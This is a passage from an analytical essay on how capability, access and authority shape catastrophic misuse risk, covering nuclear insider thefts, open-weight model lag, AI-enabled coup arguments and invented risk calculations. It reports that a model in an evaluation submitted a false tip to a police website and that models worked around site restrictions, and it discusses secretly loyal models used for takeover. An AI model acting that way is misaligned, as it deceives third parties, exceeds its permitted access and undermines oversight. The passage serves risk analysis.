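The case is much less informative about whether access can make up for ordinary ability. Ivins was a trained scientist who worked with anthrax, so if he was guilty he had both access and capability. The committee found that the flask could not have been the immediate source of the material in the letters, so whoever sent them had done further laboratory work. It could not determine how much skill this work required. The published science doesn't establish whether a less able colleague with the same access would have succeeded.

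### Theft of nuclear material

The record for nuclear material is longer and points more consistently to insiders. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took material in loose form, such as powder or liquid, without anyone noticing that it was missing. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for these thefts too. This is unconfirmed but reasonable, since an outsider would have trouble removing material from a guarded site without leaving any sign. In *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security*, Bunn (2023) made the slightly weaker claim that insiders were involved in "nearly all" of the known cases.

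One of the first well-documented thefts took place in 1992 at Podolsk in Russia, where Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from his plant. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to take a much larger amount, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had stopped them.

In a survey of nuclear security specialists that Bunn and Sagan cite, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to several insiders working together. But conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider crime at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Hiring more guards also gives more people access, and guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in that database.

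Access was the deciding factor in Smirnov's theft. He already worked where the material was kept, so he did not need exceptional skill to take it. None of these thefts led to a nuclear explosion, and a thief who wanted a weapon would still have needed a great deal of expertise and equipment, or a buyer who had them. The record is strong evidence that insiders are the people who obtain nuclear material, but much weaker evidence that they could do anything catastrophic with it alone. Some insiders have damaged nuclear plants directly, which does not require removing material or building a weapon.

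### Why insiders are hard to count

Bunn and Sagan's finding is about the share of thieves who were insiders, which people easily confuse with the share of insiders who become thieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people worked with nuclear material for 30 years and that insiders committed all 20 known thefts in that time. The rate would still be only one theft for every 300,000 years of employment, so a manager who treated each employee as a probable thief would almost always be wrong.

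The true rate could be higher, because some thefts are never discovered. Those thefts probably involve more insiders than outsiders, since a quiet theft by an employee is easier to miss than an armed raid. Many cases also stop short of theft, for example when an employee considers stealing something but decides against it, or resigns after a quarrel. Research that Bunn and Sagan cite suggests that people systematically under-report warning signs among their colleagues.

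Of the 46 people who took part in Oeschger and Jenal's discussions, most of them working scientists, one reported involvement in a suspected case of deliberate misuse of biological material. This suggests that biology laboratories also have suspicious incidents that don't appear in any public list. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are.

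The figures for outsiders are at least as poor. Nuclear sites have fences and armed guards to keep outsiders away, so outsiders rarely succeed and many presumably never try. Most of the thefts that do happen are therefore by people the guards let in. If a site took down its fences, the share of thefts by insiders would fall, even though its employees would be no more honest. The record of insider thefts shows who gets past existing defences, which helps in deciding where to improve them, but it doesn't show how dangerous outsiders would be at a site with weaker protection.

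### Grades of access to AI models

AI developers can also choose who gets access to their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a spectrum of access from models a company keeps for internal use to models anyone can download. Four levels of access matter most for misuse.

| Grade | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
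|---|---|---|
| Public, hosted | Anyone with an account | Refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts |
| Verified users | People whose identity or purpose the developer has checked | The same, knowing who is behind each account |
| Restricted release | A few organisations that the developer has chosen | The same, with far fewer users to watch |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing |

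As Zhang explains, developers' safety policies can tie these grades to a model's abilities. A developer might release a model only to verified users if it crosses a lower danger threshold, and not release it to the public at all if it crosses a higher one. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of concerns about cybersecurity.

Restricting a model's release also keeps it from people who would use it for defence, such as engineers looking for flaws in their own software. When only a few organisations can use a model, their employees become insiders with access that an outsider might want to steal or buy. Staff at the developer may have the most access because they can work with unreleased models, so an unremarkable employee there could for a time have better AI than a brilliant scientist elsewhere.

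### How far behind open-weight models are

How long that advantage lasts depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index combining many tests and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

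These numbers change daily. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI and gives a similar estimate of its own, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

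The gap also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In biology, the gap has sometimes been very small. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. As the novice trials showed, a high score on such questions does not mean that a user can finish the work with the model's help.

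With a lag this short, restricting a hosted model only delays access to its abilities. Suppose a developer builds a model in January that can give a new kind of dangerous help, keeps it private until May, and then releases it to the public with strong safeguards. If an open-weight model matches it three months later, anyone can get the same help without safeguards by August. The safeguards delayed public access to that help by three months, and keeping the model private delayed it by another four. Raschka's figures leave out the private period because he compares open-weight models only with proprietary models that the public can use. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

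Seven months is long enough for software companies to fix many flaws if they have early use of the model, but probably too short for a country to develop a vaccine or rebuild a water system. Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting open-weight releases, but Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and declined to impose one.

The delay may well be longer for some dangerous abilities than for general ones, because an open-weight developer can leave hazardous material out of a model's training, and two models with equal overall scores may differ a lot on one subject. The largest models also need powerful computers, which a user has to buy or rent. These obstacles are still weaker than physical barriers. A person can copy a model's weights any number of times at almost no cost, while an outsider who wants an item that an employee can handle has to obtain that particular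 item. Within a year or two, the gifted outsider and the ordinary employee are likely to have much the same AI, but the difference in their physical access will remain.

### A small model with a web connection

AI systems can themselves have more or less access, and an incident in 2026 shows how much this matters. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, falsely indicating that it might have information about a real killing. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later.

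This was not misuse, because nobody had asked the model to deceive the police. It also required little intelligence. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places Haiku in the company's "small, fast model class", and filling in a web form is easy for any modern model. The model could affect a police website because it had a live internet connection. A far more intelligent model without one could have written a more convincing tip but could not have submitted it.

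Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also said it was changing how it trains its models to make such behaviour less likely. Better training may reduce mistakes, but disconnecting the model stops any that remain from reaching a real website during a test.

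Capability still affected how serious such incidents were. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. The company judged these cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September, and said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, Haiku's tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

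## Authority: the power to direct people and institutions

Nobody at the Philadelphia police acted on the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted. A police commander who wanted detectives to look at that murder again could have ordered them to. The commander would not need to know as much about the case as the detectives, or know how the website handles tips, because other people would do the work.

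Authority is the recognised power to give orders. It differs from access because the person who holds it acts through other people. A technician at a power company can reach one control system, but even a commander who cannot operate any system can order a hundred technicians to operate theirs.

A person who relies on authority could not do the harm if everyone else refused to go along, which usually distinguishes authority from access.

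A person can have authority without any legal basis for it. Shoko Asahara held no public office, but the members of Aum Shinrikyo treated his orders as binding. Authority does require more than obedience. The thieves who kidnapped the families of two Northern Bank managers coerced both men into complying, which anyone with a weapon can attempt, but neither manager thought the thieves had any right to give orders.

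### Hard cases

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, deliberately crashed the aircraft in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died, three times the threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Lubitz was alone at the controls and knew how to fly, so he did not need anyone to follow an order. The crash was therefore not a case of authority, even though a co-pilot holds a position of trust and can give instructions to cabin crew.

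The captain had more authority but had left the cockpit and could not get back in. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers away from the controls, and the door kept the captain out too. The deciding factor was access, combined with the ordinary skill of a trained pilot. Within days, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, but it relaxed this advice in 2016.

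The president of the United States has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, neither military advisers nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but they have no formal role in deciding whether it is wise. However, the president cannot launch the weapons personally and depends on other people to pass on the order and carry it out.

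It is unclear how likely officers are to refuse an order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military must follow legal orders but not illegal ones. When a senator asked what would happen after an officer objected, he said he did not know exactly. In 1973 the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training, and later discharged him, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual White House orders. He had no legal veto over a nuclear order, so this check depended on commanders choosing to comply.

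The chief executive of an AI company has both authority and access, because authority can produce access. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that senior leaders who might secretly alter a company's models face weaker constraints than other insiders. Leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. An executive who has never handled a model's weights might therefore get them by asking. Junior engineers who train models already have hands-on access, and their actions attract less notice.

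Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. These cases are good evidence that staff may go along with wrongdoing for years, but weaker evidence that they would go along with mass harm, since an employee who helps falsify test results might still refuse to help kill people.

AI companies are also where access and authority are hardest to tell apart. If software agents do much of a company's work, a person with the right account can direct thousands of them. Soldiers who know their general would notice an impostor, but an agent may check little beyond which account sent the instruction. Someone who steals a chief executive's login could therefore gain the chief executive's authority over those agents.

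### Borrowed skill and the chance of refusal

A leader with authority can use other people's capability and access. Asahara did not need to understand chemistry, because his followers included a trained organic chemist. This makes AI's advice less valuable to a commander than to someone without authority. A general can usually summon an expert, but may lack people willing to carry out a monstrous order.

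Refusals to follow orders have sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. They wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

Even when subordinates are allowed to refuse an order to kill, too few may do so to stop the killing. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942, its commander received orders to have his men shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, but only a dozen or so accepted at first. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it, which was far too few to prevent the massacre.

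Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s suggest that people refuse more readily when somebody else has already refused. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In an early version, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum shock. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, and only 4 of 40 people continued to the maximum. Some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the difference between the versions is large.

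The number of people a plan requires also matters. Suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and any refusal stops the plan. If the plan needs ten people, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 100 people, it is 0.95^100, or under 1%.

In practice, refusals are not independent, because one can set off others, and a leader can pick loyal people in advance or replace those who object, as the commander at Józefów could. People also can't refuse an order whose purpose they don't understand. Still, a leader who needs fewer people is less likely to meet someone who refuses.

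### Could AI remove the need for cooperation?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, illegitimately take over a country. They wrote the paper for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. Such a takeover need not kill anyone, but a ruler who no longer needed other people's cooperation would be free of one of the main restraints on ordering mass killing.

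Reduced to its steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A small group that wants to seize power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work, including fighting, administration and planning.
3. Governments and armed forces will give AI much of this work, partly because they fear falling behind rivals that do.
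4. Some of this AI will serve a few individuals, whatever the law requires.
5. Those individuals could then seize power without winning over many other people.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways the fourth step might happen. A head of government or a military leader could insist on systems that are openly loyal to them personally. The head of an AI project could train models with a secret loyalty, and those models might pass security tests and then go into military equipment. Or a few senior people could have the most capable AI to themselves for a time and use it for strategy, weapons development, persuasion and hacking to gain power over everyone else. This last way depends less on authority than on exclusive access to a capable model.

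History supports the first premise well. The second premise is hard to dispute for office work, but less certain for soldiers and police, who have to be physically present. Even in military work, though, the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude could be deployed to identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

The argument matters even if the third premise is only partly true. In the earlier example, replacing 90 of the 100 people with obedient machines would raise the plan's chance of full compliance from under 1% to about 60%. Partial automation could therefore remove much of the protection even while an army still had many human soldiers.

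The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because other people have strong reasons to keep it from coming true. A parliament is unlikely to pay knowingly for an army that would obey illegal orders from the president, and generals would not want an army that ignored them. The argument holds only if these people miss the danger or lack the power to stop it.

Democracies have courts, legislatures and elections to stop such a leader, but South Korea's recent experience suggests that these checks can depend partly on soldiers and police not pressing on with their orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. There, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the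 half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police with making the quick vote possible. Machines that carried out every order might have kept the lawmakers out.

Institutions have more power years before a coup attempt, when a legislature can decide what automated forces may do and whose orders they accept. Whether checks and balances can prevent a coup therefore depends on whether lawmakers act before these systems are in place.

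Rivals may also have equally good AI. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by only months, so a long monopoly on AI capability looks unlikely. This is a good response to the concern about exclusive access, although a developer's unreleased models could be further ahead. It is a weaker response to the concern about loyal armed forces, because a citizen with the same model as a general would not have the general's drones or the authority to command them.

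The AI itself might also refuse to help with a coup. If every copy of a model refused, that would restore the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide, and perhaps make it more reliable. But whoever controls the model's training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas a plotter with a human army has to win people over or replace them. Developers also keep research versions without the usual safeguards, such as the one Anthropic gave to the PhD biologists in its virus-planning trial.

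A model's refusals can still hinder misuse by its own developer. A chief executive who wanted a version that would help with a coup would have to obtain it, and the company could require several people to approve its use. Any of them could refuse, which would restore some of the human check. A plotter would also have to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards. That should make a cautious person hesitate, though people have attempted coups with unreliable allies before.

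### Deaths from state violence and from terrorism

People who command states have killed many more civilians than people who don't, as we would expect if authority is as dangerous as this argument implies. The Global Terrorism Database, from the University of Maryland, records more than 200,000 attacks by non-state actors worldwide between 1970 and 2020, which killed somewhat under half a million people, including attackers. In Rwanda in 1994, government forces and their allies killed about 500,000 to 800,000 people in roughly 100 days. Usual estimates for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, from 1975 to 1979, are 1.5 to 2 million deaths, including deaths from starvation and disease, which is at least three times the database's total.

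*One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War* (Eck and Hultman, 2007), however, found that rebel groups were generally more violent than governments, which killed relatively few civilians except in the few years with mass killings. The study used Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) data on deliberate killings of civilians by governments and organised groups from 1989 to 2004. Governments killed more civilians in total because of those exceptional years, above all 1994. State violence therefore has the same heavy-tailed pattern as terrorism, with a much larger worst case.

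The two datasets have different gaps and partly overlap. The Maryland database covers only non-state actors by definition, and it has no complete record for 1993. UCDP counts a government or group only in years when it kills at least 25 civilians, and it leaves out killings of prisoners in government custody. A massacre by an organised group such as Islamic State can appear in both. Neither source counts famine caused by a government's policy, so the comparison probably understates the deaths states have caused. These problems are not large enough to reverse the result for the worst cases.

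The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to authority. A government usually has more money, weapons, trained staff and time than a terrorist group, so directing it gives its leaders a great deal of capability and access. An unsuccessful terrorist leader may have had plenty of authority over a group that had little of either.

It also compares kinds of organisation, whereas the choice between the outsider and the employee is between individuals. At a rough guess, two or three thousand people have led a national government since 1970. On average, they have each caused far more deaths than a terrorist has, but a handful account for most of those deaths and the great majority never ordered a massacre. A new head of government is therefore unlikely to order one, though the harm would be extreme if it happened.

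Past deaths also don't show how much AI would add to either kind of threat. Most terrorists have lacked the means to kill on the scale of a state, and AI could give them those means. A government that already has an army may gain little from another weapon but could gain a lot from machines that never refuse orders.

### Who commands the models

Safeguards against weight theft and malicious customers depend on the AI company wanting to stop the dangerous person. Someone with authority over the model does not need to steal it. The company's leaders can change what the model refuses to do. A government may be able to order or pressure them to change it, a possibility that developers' safety policies largely leave out.

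Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing show unusually clearly who would have this authority. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly control 50.1% of the vote. They do so through a holding company called Founder LLC, which owns a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose their voting control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

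The 50.1% covers general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a separate trust elects most of the board. It is less clear how independent the trust would be in a serious dispute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

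Votes are an indirect kind of authority. An executive can tell an engineer to retrain Claude, and the board can remove the executive, but a founder cannot use the special share to give that instruction. The founders' control mainly limits who could stop them, since outside investors cannot outvote them. Popular AI notes that this could protect long-term research from investors who want faster profits, but that it also concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable uses in a small group. Whether this makes misuse less likely depends on whether the founders or the people who would pressure them are the greater danger, which cannot be determined from the share structure.

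A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, concerned this kind of authority over a model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.

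The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in a sensitive military mission abroad. An official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Hegseth complained in a post that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The court discussed the post in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

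On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind the decision lets agencies exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority thought Anthropic could manipulate Claude without one, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the court's opinion that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once.

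The majority held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar objection. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the distinction between a published contract term and secret sabotage is fair.

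The ruling is limited as evidence about danger. The judges gave the department considerable deference on national security and found ample support for its conclusion. They did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and they considered the risk that Claude would fail to do something, which is very different from the risk that a developer would use its model to cause mass harm. In August, a federal court in California had set aside a separate designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

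The majority's point about training matters for misuse whatever happens to the legal ruling. A developer that can train a model to refuse surveillance work could also train it to favour the developer, which is the secret loyalty that Davidson and his colleagues fear. But a government that can make a supplier remove every restriction has one fewer party that might refuse an unlawful order. Changing suppliers would not solve the department's problem, since another company would have trained the replacement. The department could train an open-weight model itself, but its own officials would then decide what the model refuses to do.

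## How the three factors combine

Few people have capability, access and authority at once. To compare a gifted outsider with an ordinary employee, for example, an analyst needs a rule for weighing the factors each one has against those each one lacks. That rule also determines how much AI matters when it raises only capability.

### Four rules for combining capability and access

Suppose an analyst scores each person's capability and access from 0 to 1. The outsider gets 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for access, and the employee gets 0.3 and 0.9. AI then raises the outsider's capability to 1 and the employee's to 0.8. These scores are invented, and the results in the table can be compared only within a row.

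| Rule | Outsider without AI | Outsider with AI | Employee without AI | Employee with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Take the lower score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Let capability replace missing access | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Adding the three factors implies that a given gain in capability raises the risk by the same amount for everyone, even a person with no access. Addition suits resources that people can exchange at a steady rate, as they often can with money and time. The CSIS ladder works this way if any one rung is enough. But an additive score overstates the threat from someone who lacks only one essential factor.

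Multiplying capability by access makes sense when a plan requires both and a person may lack either. Doubling a person's capability then doubles the threat they pose, so AI adds the most threat in absolute terms where access is already high. It adds none for a person with no access.

Taking the lower score assumes that the scarcer factor sets the limit. Under this rule, AI makes no difference to the outsider, who was limited by access. It makes a large difference to the employee until their capability score reaches 0.9, which is their access score, and none after that.

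Under substitution, a person can use one factor to make up for another. In the table, capability counts as access at half its value, so the outsider's effective access is 0.45 and the product is 0.41. This is the only rule under which the outsider is the greater threat without AI. How far real people can turn skill into access is disputed, and a lower rate would make the employee the greater threat again.

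With AI, the employee is the greater threat under all four rules. This is partly because the example gives the employee a much bigger boost, on the assumption that the outsider had little left to learn.

### Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model biological risk as a sequence of N steps from an actor's intent to a biological event. The actor has to pass every step, so they multiply the chances of passing each one. They assume that the chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle, and is close to one for powerful actors. They also assume that power follows a power-law distribution, with a great many weak actors and very few powerful ones.

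Weak actors are therefore more numerous, but each powerful actor is more likely to succeed. Which matters more depends on the number of steps required. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of passing each step, and ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes among weak actors | Expected successes among powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
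| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.3 |

Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion more generally. If an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

AI could shorten the chain by doing a step for the user, or it could improve the user's odds at each step. Small improvements can have a large effect because the odds multiply across steps. If AI raised the weak actors' chance of success at each step from 20% to 30% in the five-step example, their expected successes would rise from 3.2 to 24. The powerful actors could not gain nearly as much, because their chance at each step was already close to 100%.

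Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, demonstrates this compounding with scores from an OpenAI trial. Half of the trial's 100 participants had a chatbot as well as the internet, and experts scored everyone's written answers on five tasks. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, drew 10,000 random combinations and multiplied the five scores in each. The average product was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. An improvement of about 28% on each task is enough to produce that threefold difference. But the trial had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so much of the increase could come from chance differences in the scores, which grow when the scores are multiplied. The scores also measured planning on paper, which Walsh acknowledges is distinct from carrying out a plan.

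When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Multiplying the scores then gives much the same result as taking the lowest one. For example, someone with a 90% chance at each of two steps and a 1% chance at a third has an overall chance of 0.81%. Perfect help with the two easy steps would raise this only to 1%, while doubling the chance at the hard step would raise it to 1.62%.

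Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, takes this logic much further. He argues that one step towards the most dangerous kind of biological agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. Only a well-resourced group that intended harm could complete that step, so the number of weak actors would hardly matter, and AI that helped them with only the other steps would hardly matter either. His conclusion depends entirely on that one estimate, which comes from theoretical reasoning, and he acknowledges that empirical data are lacking.

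Nelson has also warned against concentrating on weak actors. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They think people working on AI and biological risk focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

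The chain model is less useful for comparing the outsider with the employee because it gives each actor a single amount of power. Someone with great skill and no access might have the same total as someone with great access and no skill, although AI would help them very differently. Separating skill from access requires a slightly different calculation.

### A worked example with three groups

This example involves a harmful act that requires one kind of skill and one kind of access. Novices have neither training nor a relevant job. Specialists have the training but do not work at the target, while insiders work there. The numbers are invented and describe no real weapon or place. The number of willing actors is an average, so 0.001 willing insiders means roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance that there is one.

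| Group | Willing actors | Chance of enough skill | Chance of enough access | Expected successes | Chance of enough skill with AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.1 | 0.0500 |
| Specialists | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0060 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |
| Insiders | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | | 0.0115 | | 0.0628 |

A willing insider has a 50% chance of success without AI, and a willing novice has a 0.05% chance. One insider is therefore 1,000 times as dangerous as one novice. Yet novices account for about 43% of the total risk and insiders for about 4%, because there are 10,000 times as many willing novices.

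Population figures give some support to the base-rate argument for worrying about novices. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, uses figures of about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science and technology subjects, and 200 million others. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass harm, there would be, on average, about 220 without a PhD in laboratory biology and 0.15 with one.

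In the example, AI makes novices ten times as likely to have enough skill. The total risk rises more than fivefold, and the novices' share of it grows to about 80%. An insider with AI is still 160 times as dangerous as a novice with AI, so whether insiders or novices pose the greater risk still depends on whether one compares individuals or populations.

This result comes mainly from the tenfold increase in novices' skill. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no increase close to that size with mid-2025 models, although later models may help novices more. If AI doubled specialists' skill, helped insiders as in the table and did nothing for novices, the total would be 0.0178 and the novices' share would fall to 28%.

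Access limits how much skill can raise the chance of success. Even with perfect skill, a novice would have only a 5% chance, a tenth of the insider's chance without AI. Novices could exceed that limit only by gaining more access, perhaps by using their new skill to get it.

Restricting access also becomes more valuable as skill spreads. Halving novices' access after AI has arrived cuts the total by 40%, from 0.0628 to 0.0378, whereas doing so before AI would have cut it by 22%. Model safeguards that halved novices' skill would have the same effect, because the two factors multiply. The choice between them therefore depends on which is more practical. Removing every insider would reduce the total by only about 1%.

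### If intent differs between groups

The worked example assumes that one in a million people in each group is willing to cause harm, and that there are 10 million novices, 100,000 specialists and 1,000 insiders. In reality, the rate may differ between groups. Employers screen insiders, which should make willing ones rarer, but a grievance against an employer or a long interest in a dangerous subject could make them more common.

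Righetti assumes that people with more training are more likely to try to make a virus. He estimates that about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs who had the ability would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and technology graduates and 0.01 in a million others. If specialists and insiders in the worked example were likewise ten times as willing as novices, novices would account for 7% of the risk without AI and 28% with it. For insiders alone to contribute as much risk as novices, they would have to be ten times as willing without AI and more than 60 times as willing with it.

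Righetti also assumes that AI increases intent. He doubles the rate of attempts among the two less-trained groups in his AI scenario and leaves the PhDs' rate unchanged. The assumption is plausible because people are more likely to try something that looks feasible, but nobody has measured the effect.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It holds that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and recommends keeping those means away from poorly resourced actors. The historical record cannot settle whether this is right, because attacks would be equally rare if few people were willing. Ten willing novices, each with a 1% chance of having enough skill and a 5% chance of access, produce an expected 0.005 successes.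 An average of 0.1 willing novices with the same access produces the same number if all of them have enough skill. AI that made skill ten times as common would multiply the risk by ten in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

### If skill and access go together

Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are independent, meaning that a skilled novice is no more likely than an unskilled one to have access. But the same job or course often provides both skill and access. Suppose 25% of skilled novices have access, while the rate for all novices stays at 5%. The chance that a novice has both then rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, and the group's contribution without AI rises from 0.005 to 0.025.

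AI now makes a smaller proportional difference. It gives skill to people who did not have it, and only about 4.8% of them have access. The chance that a novice has both rises from 0.25% to about 0.68%, which is less than threefold instead of tenfold. The absolute increase is about 0.43 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.45 points in the original example. AI's effect, reported as a multiple, could therefore look large or small depending on how skill and access overlapped beforehand.

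Even with perfect overlap, no more than 5% of novices could have both factors, because the chance of having both can't exceed the chance of having the scarcer one. When the scores are probabilities, the lower score is therefore the highest possible value for the combination. The limit stays at 5% only if AI doesn't change access. If new skill also doubled novices' access to 10%, their contribution with AI would be 0.1 instead of 0.05, again assuming independence.

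### Authority as another route

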